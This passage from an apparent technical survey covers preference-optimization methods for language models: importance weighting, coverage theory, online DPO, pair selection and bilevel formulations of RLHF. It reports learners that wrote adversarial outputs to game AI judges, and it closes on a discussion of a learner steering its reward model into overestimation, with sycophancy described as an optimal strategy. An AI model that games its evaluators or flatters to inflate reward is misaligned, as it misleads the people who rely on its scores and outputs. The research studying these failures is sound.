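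Weighted preference optimization (WPO) avoids the difficulty by leaving out the denominator. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) imagine the learner writing endless pairs of responses and keeping only those in the dataset. Each recorded pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, so they multiply the pair's DPO loss by that product, which they treat as a constant during the update.

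Ackermann and colleagues object that this is a correct importance weight only if the sampler gave every response the same probability. In the egg example, the learner's own informative pairs would be 11% A–B, 22% A–C and 67% B–C. WPO's weights, applied to the sampler's data, give 38%, 25% and 38%, because the sampler's preference for short answers still affects the result. Zhou and colleagues' derivation is valid for a dataset in which each pair appears once, but it shows only which of the recorded pairs the learner would write most often. Omitting the denominator also makes the method usable on data like UltraFeedback.

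They tested WPO there, on 63,000 pairs from other models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for a Mistral 7B model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-Instruct 8B, averaged over five runs. MT-Bench scores barely changed. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, WPO beat DPO by 1 to 3 points on three of the four summarisation models but did worse on both chatbot models. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) includes WPO in a study of speech generation and notes that it changes each pair's weight but keeps DPO's objective.

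Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, keep the denominator and assume that the reference model was the sampler. They use importance weights to keep DPO's regularisation close to a true KL penalty. Near the start of training, DPO restrains the learner through a term in the squared gap between implicit rewards. If the learner had written the pairs, this term would push it in the same direction as the KL penalty. When the reference model wrote them, this stops being true as the learner moves away from that model, and the term can push probability towards responses outside the data. In an example with four responses, the two directions agreed when $\beta$ was large but could be opposed when it was small. With importance weights, they stayed close throughout.

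Another approach is to estimate the sampler and limit the damage if the estimate is wrong. In causal inference, as *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains, a doubly robust estimator combines importance weights with a model of outcomes and needs only one of them to be correct. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to the quantity that IPO maximises, the rate at which the learner's responses beat the sampler's. Let $\hat{\mu}$ be an estimate of the sampler, $\hat{g}(x, y, y')$ a preference model's estimate of the chance that $y$ beats $y'$, and $z$ the label, which is 1 if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Each record contributes

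$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat{g}(x, y, y_1) + \hat{g}(x, y, y_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\hat{\mu}(y_1 \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\hat{\mu}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\big(z - \hat{g}(x, y_1, y_2)\big)$$

The first part uses the preference model to estimate how often the learner's fresh responses would beat the recorded ones. The second corrects that estimate with real labels. If the preference model predicts 60% for a type of pair that $y_1$ wins 70% of the time, the final bracket averages 0.1, and the importance ratios reweight that correction to apply to the learner's responses. If the preference model is right, the bracket averages zero, so errors in $\hat{\mu}$ add no bias.

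With enough data and a weak KL penalty, the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so errors of 0.1 and 0.2 contribute about 0.02, up to a constant. Xu and colleagues' corresponding bound for PPO contains only the reward model's error. Their bound for DPO contains only the error in the sampler, assuming the sampler and the reference model are meant to be the same.

They checked the estimator on film reviews, where they knew both the sampler and the true preferences. The error still fell as data accumulated when they replaced either the preference model with random numbers or the sampler with an untuned base model. When they replaced both, the error hardly improved after 800 comparisons. Trained on Reddit summaries with an imperfect estimate of the sampler, their method beat IPO in 98.5% of comparisons and the strongest of seven DPO variants in 57.5%. On Anthropic's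 dialogue data, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and was about level with DPO.

Barla and colleagues argue that there is no need to estimate the sampler. They split the dataset into parts, train a cautious variant of DPO on each, and favour responses that all the resulting models give a reasonable probability. For a finite set of prompts and responses, they prove that the result competes with any model whose responses the data cover well. Earlier guarantees of this kind for DPO-like methods required knowing the sampler or a model that the data cover well. The sampler still determines which models the guarantee includes, but the training loss does not use its probabilities. Each answer requires running several models, and generation slows down when they disagree.

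### The cost of long responses

The importance weight for a response is a product with one factor per token. If the learner makes each token 5% more probable than the sampler did, the weight is 1.6 for a 10-token response, 132 for 100 tokens and about 40 billion for 500. The weight for a pair is the product of its two response weights. A few records can then dominate the loss. The estimate is still correct on average, but it varies enormously from one dataset to another.

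Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100,000 weighted pairs of 100-token responses are worth about 13,500 unweighted pairs. With 1,000-token responses, they are worth less than one unweighted pair. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound has the same weakness because it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

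Every practical method therefore gives up part of the correction. Nguyen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues clip large ratios. Zhou and colleagues replace the probability of a response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then adjust for how confident the learner is about each token, so that its own responses to open-ended prompts don't get low weights. Ackermann and colleagues raise their weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of $10^{17}$ into 1.04. They liken this to averaging over tokens, but for their 106-token chatbot answers, averaging would mean an exponent closer to 0.01. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, which is hard to explain if the weights accounted for most of the method's performance.

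PPL avoids the multiplication by averaging log ratios over a few steps, so it suits long agent transcripts better than importance weighting does, provided that the sampler's probabilities are available. Importance weights are most reliable when the learner is still close to the sampler, which is when they are least needed. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive the weights for DPO pairs and then set them all to one, arguing that their sampler stays close to the learner and that estimating the weights is noisy and takes a lot of computation. Sampling new responses from the learner avoids the ratios. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with Mistral, it also helped far more than weighting the old pairs did. Unweighted DPO on a dataset with the learner's own responses added reached a win rate of 37.9%.

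## Sampling comparisons from the learner itself

Many researchers think offline training can be fixed by having the current learner write both responses in every pair, without changing the DPO loss. They believe the problem lies in which responses annotators compare. Their argument depends on coverage.

### Coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the target's probability for a response and the sampler's:

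$$C_{\max} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

This is a harsh measure, because a single rare string can make it enormous even if the string closely resembles others that the sampler writes often. Kim and colleagues use a gentler one. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, $\phi(x, y)$, and define coverage as the smallest $C$ for which

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\pi^*}\big(v^\top \phi\big) \;\le\; C \cdot \operatorname{Var}_{\mu}\big(v^\top \phi\big) \quad \text{for every direction } v$$

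where the variances are taken within each prompt and averaged over prompts. The variance appears because a comparison carries information about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. Lower values of $C$ mean better coverage.

Suppose the sampler is a model that answers the egg question with either a vague paragraph, 99% of the time, or a precise line, 1% of the time. Annotators prefer the line in 61% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives each answer half the time, so $C_{\max}$ is 50. If a single feature marks which answer was given, its variance is 0.25 under the target and 0.0099 under the sampler, so $C$ is 25. Only 2% of the sampler's pairs contain both answers, compared with 50% of the target's.

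So about 20 of 1,000 labelled pairs compare the line with the paragraph. Within one standard error of the DPO estimate, the learner could give the line anywhere from 1% to 99% of the time. If the pairs had come from the target itself, the range would be 29% to 71%.

Nobody can sample from the target, but the learner moves towards it. A first round of 10,000 labels gives a range of 19% to 81%. Even at the ends of that range, about 31% of the learner's own pairs contain both answers, so a second round of 10,000 labels narrows the range to 41% to 59%. The original sampler would need about 156,000 labels to match the two rounds' 20,000. But a first round of only 1,000 labels could easily leave the learner at 99%, where its next pairs would be as uninformative as the first ones.

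### Fresh samples without fresh labels

An earlier argument, based on coverage, supports sampling new responses without collecting new labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RLHF when both start from the same fixed preference dataset. It proves that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the sampler must cover the responses of every model the learner could become, and that RLHF can work with less coverage.

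Song and colleagues' counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model produces only two. The defence of DPO already excludes such cases, but they give DPO unusually favourable conditions by letting its implicit rewards on the two covered responses be almost exactly right, not only the gap between them. If both rewards are too low by 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, each of these responses gets 37% of its correct probability, and the remaining 63% goes to the response that the reference model never produces. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

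RLHF avoids this outcome because it measures the KL penalty on text that the learner has just written. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained learner satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

and the data need to cover only models within that distance. Song and colleagues call this local coverage. They concede that the same counterexample would defeat RLHF if the reward model could output unlimited scores, but developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

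The separation holds, but both coverage conditions are problematic for language models. Global coverage requires every response to have a probability of at least $1/C$, and there are $10^{94}$ possible strings of twenty tokens, so $C$ must be at least $10^{94}$. Local coverage may also be poor. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, and by Song and colleagues' calculation, a model within that limit could give half its probability to a response that is about $10^{17}$ times less likely under the reference model.

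They propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty on unlabelled text from the learner. For Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49, though PPO still had a higher win rate. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Part of the advantage of online training therefore comes from properly enforcing the KL penalty, which requires no annotator.

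### Online DPO and the shrinking region

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the dataset. Kim and colleagues study how it changes when the learner also writes the pairs that annotators label. Their learner has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x, y)}$$

with the length of $\theta$ at most $R$. The target has this form too, with parameters $\theta^*$. In each round of online DPO, the learner minimises the ordinary DPO loss on its $n$ newly labelled pairs alone, and the original reference model stays in the formula.

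For comparison, they prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from the reference model's pairs. The proof uses a family of targets that spread their probability almost evenly, together with a reference model that makes some responses very rare. No estimator can bring the worst-case error in $\theta$ much below $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of the target by any model within distance $r$ of it. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and no change to the loss can remove the factor $C(R)$. If another model generated the pairs, that model's coverage replaces $C(R)$.

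Online DPO escapes the bound by changing the sampler. If the learner is within distance $r_k$ of the target after round $k$, then with high probability its next distance is at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\, C(r_k)$$

and $A$ collects constants and slowly growing terms. The closer the learner is, the better its responses cover the target, and the more accurate the next update will be. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

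The speed of the improvement depends on how $C(r)$ grows. $C(r)$ is 1 at the target and at most $e^{2r}$ elsewhere. Suppose it equals this upper bound, the starting distance is 5, and the batches are large enough that the first round brings the distance down to 2. The next three rounds bring it to 0.10, 0.015 and 0.014. Four batches of the same size from the reference model would give a distance of about 1, and matching the online result would take about 21,000. With batches a tenth as large, the first update might leave the learner farther from the target than it started, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

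The distances also stop falling, at about 0.0135 in this example. Once coverage is nearly perfect, the size of a single batch limits the accuracy. The full comparison, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, is

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

So $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ replaces $1/\varepsilon^2$ only in the term that contains coverage. The usual $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term, the number of labels needed for statistical precision, remains. With $R = 10$, coverage of one million and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 100 million labels offline and 4.6 million online. Both methods need roughly $C(R)$ labels before they learn anything reliable, because their first batch comes from the reference model.

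Under a slightly stronger assumption about how fast coverage worsens with distance, the rounds need not be the same size. Kim and colleagues recommend a large batch at the start, when coverage is poor, then smaller batches, and a large final batch for precision. The total number of comparisons is then close to the number in the first and last batches alone.

### A designed half

Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that removes the dependence on coverage. It mixes the current learner and a fixed distribution in equal parts. They choose the fixed distribution before training by optimal design, which in statistics means choosing measurements to minimize the worst prediction error. Here the measurements are comparisons, and the design spreads them across prompts and responses so that no response's features are poorly measured.

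In the example with two egg answers, the design gives each answer half the time. Mixing it with the original model produces the precise line 25.5% of the time and raises the share of pairs containing both answers from 2% to 38%. After a first round of 1,000 labels, the learner gives the precise line between 26% and 74% of the time, so its own responses already cover the target well. In general, the design's samples in the first round guarantee this improvement, and the learner's samples in the second round make the estimates precise on responses the target gives. Two rounds are enough, with about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ is the number of features.

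The design is hard to compute. It requires a separate optimisation over the possible responses to each prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid going through all the prompts. For a real language model, the design might also favour strings that nobody would want to read. Kim and colleagues don't include this sampler in their language-model experiments.

### The experiments

On Reddit summaries, Kim and colleagues ran online DPO for five rounds with Pythia 1.4B. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs, and GPT-5 mini judged the results. The offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. On average over five runs, the online learner improved substantially, while the offline one levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of sampling from the learner, because the online learner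 also received five times as many labelled pairs, whereas the theory concerns the value of an equal number of labels.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on chat prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%. The offline figures come from three passes over fixed data for DPO and preference distillation, and five for REBEL.

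| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL, recalibrated | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Online DPO scored 4 points higher than offline DPO, and the gain was larger for distillation and REBEL. On the academic benchmarks, online and offline DPO scored nearly the same.

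Kim and colleagues had predicted REBEL's decline after the third round. REBEL measures each update from the previous learner instead of the original reference model, so the reward counts again in every round. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, repeating the RLHF update raises C from 34% after one round to 86% after three and 98% after five. The recalibrated version subtracts from the reward part of what the learner has already absorbed. It kept improving, though it ended only about a point above REBEL.

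In theory, distillation should need fewer samples than DPO, because a reward model gives an exact score gap, while an annotator gives one noisy label. Its error falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, until it reaches the reward model's error. This advantage did not appear in the chat experiments, where plain online DPO had the best length-controlled result.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

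Generating a response costs much less than having a person judge it, so a developer can generate many responses and send only the most useful pairs to annotators. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study how to choose these pairs from a fixed pool of responses that the reference model generated, before any labels exist.

They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained learner falls short of the best achievable RLHF objective. Up to constants, both bounds equal

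$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

The matrix $I$ measures how much changing the parameters in each direction would alter the target's response probabilities. $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the pairs chosen under design $D$ provide about each direction, and the dagger denotes a form of inverse. The shortfall is large if a direction matters for the learner's behaviour but the chosen pairs provide little information about it. Because the formula depends on the unknown target, Han and colleagues substitute the reference model's parameters, and they prove that this does little harm if the target is close to the reference model.

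In the egg example, a random pair of responses contains both answers 2% of the time, and a pool of eight contains both 7.7% of the time. By generating eight responses per prompt and labelling only mixed pairs, a developer could find almost four times as many useful comparisons from the same prompts. To pick out the mixed pairs, the developer must be able to tell that two answers differ, but needn't know which is better.

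In simulations with 12 features, the method's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier design method, and 58–61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, which selects pairs using the current model. Sampling pairs in proportion to the reference model's probabilities did poorly. Han and colleagues also chose either 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data to train Pythia 2.8B. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting learners beat those trained on arbitrary subsets of the same size at all three sampling temperatures. Arbitrary subsets are a weak baseline, but the simulations cast some doubt on the simplest on-policy rule, which favors comparing the responses a model writes most often.

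### Who labels every new round?

Online DPO needs an annotator in every round. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this impractical when the annotator is a person, who would have to give continuous feedback. It proposes an algorithm that updates lazily. The algorithm collects many pairs of trajectories, uses optimal design to pick the informative ones, and has people label that batch in parallel. Kim and colleagues' two-round result also favours batching, since a labelling team can manage two large batches more easily than a constant stream of small ones.

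The usual solution is an AI annotator, which is cheap and always available. But as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the learner converges to the annotator's preferences, whether or not these match people's. With more rounds, the learner then copies the annotator's mistakes more closely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that learners trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write adversarial outputs that scored well with a stronger judge and on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Using one model to label and another to evaluate, as Kim and colleagues did, is therefore a useful precaution but not sufficient.

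Retraining a reward model on fresh labels can correct errors that come from old data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter Pythia learner. A fixed 7-billion-parameter model supplied the preference labels in place of people, and smaller reward models were trained on them. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Combining the data from all rounds worked much better than keeping only the latest batch, as Kim and colleagues' algorithm does. Because the simulated annotator was correct by definition, these results concern only a reward model's errors in copying its annotator and offer no evidence that new labels can repair the annotator's own errors.

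### Responses the learner never writes

A learner that supplies its own comparisons may never produce the best answer, in which case annotators cannot choose it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls this approach passive exploration because it relies entirely on randomness in the learner's responses. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue that passive exploration can trap the learner near a local optimum. They cite a proof that the number of samples needed may grow exponentially with $1/\beta$.

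The standard remedy is optimism, which gives uncertain responses a bonus so that the learner tries them. But Li and colleagues prove that a popular form of bonus has no effect under the ordinary KL penalty. This bonus rewards a high value of $\beta \log Z(x)$, which training can raise by adding the same constant to every response's reward, leaving the optimal model unchanged. Their replacement favours responses that the reference model rarely generates, and generally performed better than online training without a bonus. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead calculates the bonus from past comparisons and directs it towards features that those comparisons cover poorly.

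Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reply that the KL penalty makes a bonus unnecessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target's probability for any response is between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's. The target therefore can't depend on a response that the reference model practically never gives. In their algorithm, the current learner writes one response of each pair and the reference model writes the other. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with $\log T$.

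However, Wu and colleagues' bound also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kim and colleagues used for chat. Greedy sampling may therefore be efficient as the number of rounds grows but very slow at first. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about whether the penalties used in practice are strong enough for the bound to be useful.

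Features can also help, because a comparison between two responses can inform the learner about a third. Song and colleagues give an example with features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$ and a reference model that gives each response a third of the time. Suppose annotators compare only the first two and prefer the second 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, a DPO learner that starts at the reference model ends with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both compared responses become less likely, and the third gets most of the probability although nobody has judged it. This is desirable if quality increases along the features, but otherwise it is a serious error. Where extrapolation is unsafe, someone has to supply the missing responses. Zhao and colleagues count the ability to do so among the strengths of off-policy data, and developers have trained successfully on pairs written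 by other models.

### What the theorems measure and assume

Kim and colleagues measure the distance to the whole target distribution. Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that many applications need only the best response, for example when a reward model picks one answer from several. For that purpose, offline comparisons from the reference model can bring the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ with a number of labels proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. In the egg example, after 10,000 offline labels the learner's probability for the precise line could still be anywhere between 19% and 81%, but the chance of identifying the wrong answer as better is below 0.1%.

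This result is consistent with the offline lower bound, because ranking the best answer first is easier than reproducing a distribution. But the result requires the best response to beat every alternative by a fixed margin under every reward function the learner might fit. Open-ended prompts often have many nearly equivalent answers, and a small change in wording could eliminate the margin.

Kim and colleagues' theorem for online DPO also depends on strong assumptions. The features stay fixed while $\theta$ changes, which is closer to training a final layer on a frozen network than to fine-tuning a whole language model. The target must belong to the learner's family. If it doesn't, they say, the result includes an additional error term that more rounds would not necessarily remove. They also assume that the target's responses vary in every feature direction, and the results quoted above take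 $\beta$ to be about $1/R$, which keeps the rewards bounded.

Even with these assumptions, the bound, like Yun and colleagues' bounds, is too loose for practical use. Its constant is $52\,e^{4\beta R}$, or about 2,800 when $\beta R = 1$, and the bound grows at least quadratically with the number of features when distances are measured in the ordinary way. With 100 features and perfect coverage, the theorem requires tens of millions of labels per round. Online DPO improved with far smaller datasets, so the theorem is useful mainly for suggesting a plausible mechanism for the gains.

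## Counting the learner's effect on later data

Online DPO collects new pairs from the learner, but its updates do not account for how the learner affects later pairs. Some researchers argue that fresh sampling is therefore not enough and the training objective should include the learner's influence on the data that will later train the reward model.

### Looking one step ahead

The three egg answers from the discussion of importance weights are a line, a paragraph and a page, with true scores of 0, 2 and 1. The reward model can only add a fixed amount $w$ for each step up in length. Suppose the reference model always writes the line, and annotators compare that line with whatever the learner writes. In training, the learner first settles on an answer, and the developer then refits $w$ to the resulting comparisons.

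If the learner writes the paragraph, the refit gives $w = 2$, and the paragraph scores 2. If it writes the page, two increases in length must account for a gap of 1, so $w = 0.5$ and the page scores 1. A learner trained to maximise its score after the refit would write the paragraph.

Standard RLHF never makes this comparison. It holds $w$ fixed while it trains the learner, and the page scores highest for any positive $w$. Refitting on pages lowers $w$ to 0.5, but the page still scores 1 and the paragraph 0.5, so the learner keeps writing pages. The reward model now correctly predicts the preference rate for every pair in its training data, but the learner still gives the worse answer. Keeping old comparisons of paragraphs wouldn't help, because $w$ would still be positive.

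This is a small case of bilevel optimization, where the inner problem is to fit $w$ and the outer problem is to choose the answer. Game theorists call this structure a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move knowing that a follower will make its best reply.

### The reward model as leader

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, gave an early bilevel formulation of RLHF, which they tested on simulated robots. RLHF in the form that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 trains a policy, collects comparisons of its behaviour, refits the reward model and starts again. Chakraborty and colleagues object that the refitting step "completely ignores" the fact that the comparisons depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the reward model. They put the reward model in the outer problem and the policy in the inner one:

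$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau_w, \tau_l \sim \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[L_\phi\big], \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ are the winning and losing recordings of the robot, and $L_\phi = \log \sigma(r_\phi(\tau_w) - r_\phi(\tau_l))$ is the log-probability that the reward model gives to the label. The only change from ordinary reward modelling is that the recordings now come from the best policy for the reward model being fitted. This adds a term to the gradient:

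$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi L_\phi\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L_\phi\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(\tau_w, \tau_l)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the usual update, which improves predictions on the existing pairs. The right-hand term favours reward models whose policies would produce pairs with more predictable labels.

The new term takes a lot of computation because it depends on how the best policy would shift after a small change in $\phi$. Calculating that shift exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every policy parameter. The paper's algorithm, A-PARL, replaces the best policy with the result of a fixed number of training steps. Its convergence proof assumes a unique best policy and exact derivatives, but a real run would have only sampled estimates of those derivatives.

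In the experiments, simulated teachers labelled pairs of recordings according to a known true reward, with some human-like mistakes added. On tasks such as walking, opening a door and pressing a button, A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than the leading methods of the time, PEBBLE and SURF. The policies for those tasks are far smaller than a language model, for which using the matrix would be infeasible.

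### From two levels to one

A year later, *SAIL* removed the matrix by using the relation between rewards and models on which DPO rests. If the learner is always the RLHF optimum for some reward, its implicit reward $s_\theta$ can replace that reward, and the inner problem disappears. What remains is the DPO objective with pairs that the learner itself writes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[L_\theta\big], \qquad L_\theta = \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

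Because $\theta$ now appears both in the loss and in the source of the pairs, the gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta L_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L_\theta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The left-hand part is the ordinary DPO gradient, and online DPO with a stop-gradient keeps only this part. *SAIL* adds the right-hand part, which makes the learner more likely to write both responses in pairs where $L_\theta$ is high, including the losing one. *SAIL* presents this as an incentive to write diverse pairs and explore efficiently.

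The addition also moves the optimum. Suppose annotators prefer a good answer to a bad one 95% of the time, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. DPO's target gives the good answer 95% of the time, but *SAIL*'s full objective is highest when the learner gives it only about 76% of the time. This is because the objective measures how well labels can be predicted, and the label is random when both answers in a pair are the same. The learner's pairs contain both answers 36% of the time at 76%, compared with 9.5% at 95%, so giving more bad answers makes the labels easier to predict on average. *PARL*'s outer objective also measures how well labels can be predicted, so it can reward the learner for making its data more predictable.

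In practice *SAIL* gives the added terms a small weight. The best settings for a 0.5-billion-parameter model were 0.2 and 0.3, and in the version where the learner both wrote and labelled new pairs, weights above 0.4 could make training unstable. At most about 30% of the responses were new in the versions that generated any. The table shows how often each trained model beat the preferred responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, in percent:

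| Method | New responses | Labels for the added data | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | No | None added | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| *SAIL*-DDP | No | The learner | 40.9 | 36.4 |
| *SAIL*-DPP | Yes | The learner | 46.7 | 50.4 |
| *SAIL*-DPR | Yes | A reward model | 42.3 | 47.2 |

The two versions that generate new responses gain 8 to 13 points over DPO, but they also use a different gradient. The experiments don't include iterative DPO as a main baseline because of the resources it requires, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain if the learner generated new pairs but training ignored its influence on them. The version without new responses also omits the extra sampling term, and it did worse than DPO on Llama-3. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, generating responses increased training time by 86%, and generating and scoring them increased it by 189%.

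The reduction to one level also assumes that the learner can represent the RLHF optimum for every reward. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, object that this assumption treats the language model as a table with a separate entry for every response. In a neural network the entries share parameters, and the closed-form solution no longer applies. They go back to two levels but avoid the matrix by training two policies for each reward model. One maximises the reward alone, and the other maximises the reward plus a small multiple of the outer objective. The difference between the two policies shows how the inner solution responds. They prove that, under an assumption that rules out bad local optima, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best outer objective with a number of samples that grows as $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$.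 They report no language-model experiments.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-level approach from pairs to ranked lists, with a similar loss of guarantees. With fixed lists and a simple family of models, the objective is convex and training reaches the global optimum. When the learner writes the lists, training is guaranteed only to approach a point where the objective is nearly flat.

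### The learner as leader

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reverse the order, so that the learner leads and the reward model follows by refitting to whatever the learner writes. They regard this order as the natural one for RLHF, although in an actual training run the updates alternate and neither side moves first. The choice of leader determines which side's objective accounts for the other's reaction. When the reward model leads, the objective is accurate prediction on the resulting data, and when the learner leads, it is a high score from the refitted reward model.

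The two orders lead to different answers to the egg question. When the reward model leads and there is no KL penalty, the learner produces pages for every positive $w$ and lines for every negative $w$. No value of $w$ makes the paragraph the learner's best reply, and $w = 0.5$ best predicts the resulting labels. When the learner leads, it produces the paragraph.

Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the ordinary RLHF objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's parameters after refitting on the learner's responses. The learner's full objective is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule, its gradient splits in two:

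$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J(\theta, \phi^*)}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J(\theta, \phi^*)}_{\text{steering term}}$$

The policy term is what PPO and similar algorithms use. The steering term multiplies the effect of the learner on the refitted parameters by the effect of those parameters on the learner's score. Gauthier and colleagues show that including it amounts to ordinary RLHF with a different reward, which they call the effective reward:

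$$\tilde r(x, y) = r_{\phi^*}(x, y) + \bar g^\top I(x, y), \qquad I(x, y) = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi \ell(x, y)$$

The influence function $I$, a tool from statistics, gives the direction and amount by which the reward model's parameters would move if the response $y$ counted slightly more in training. The reward model's loss on that response is $\ell$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. The vector $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the score over the learner's responses, so multiplying by it converts a parameter change into a change in the learner's average score.

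They use the name alignment collapse for what happens when training omits the second part. The learner moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses fails to restore a good target. Their informal account describes a chase in which the reward model may correct one error, but by then the learner has moved on to another region where its scores are unreliable. (Another 2026 paper uses the same name for an unrelated loss of safety during fine-tuning.)

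### Does steering correct errors or reward them?

$F$ reflects what people want only through the refitted reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe a foresighted learner as "naturally self-correcting", because it discounts responses that the reward model overrates. But they also write that responses that push the reward model towards overestimating their reward "receive a positive implicit bonus". Elsewhere they describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a learner that can steer the reward model into overestimation. These descriptions conflict, and which one is right depends on how the reward model is trained.

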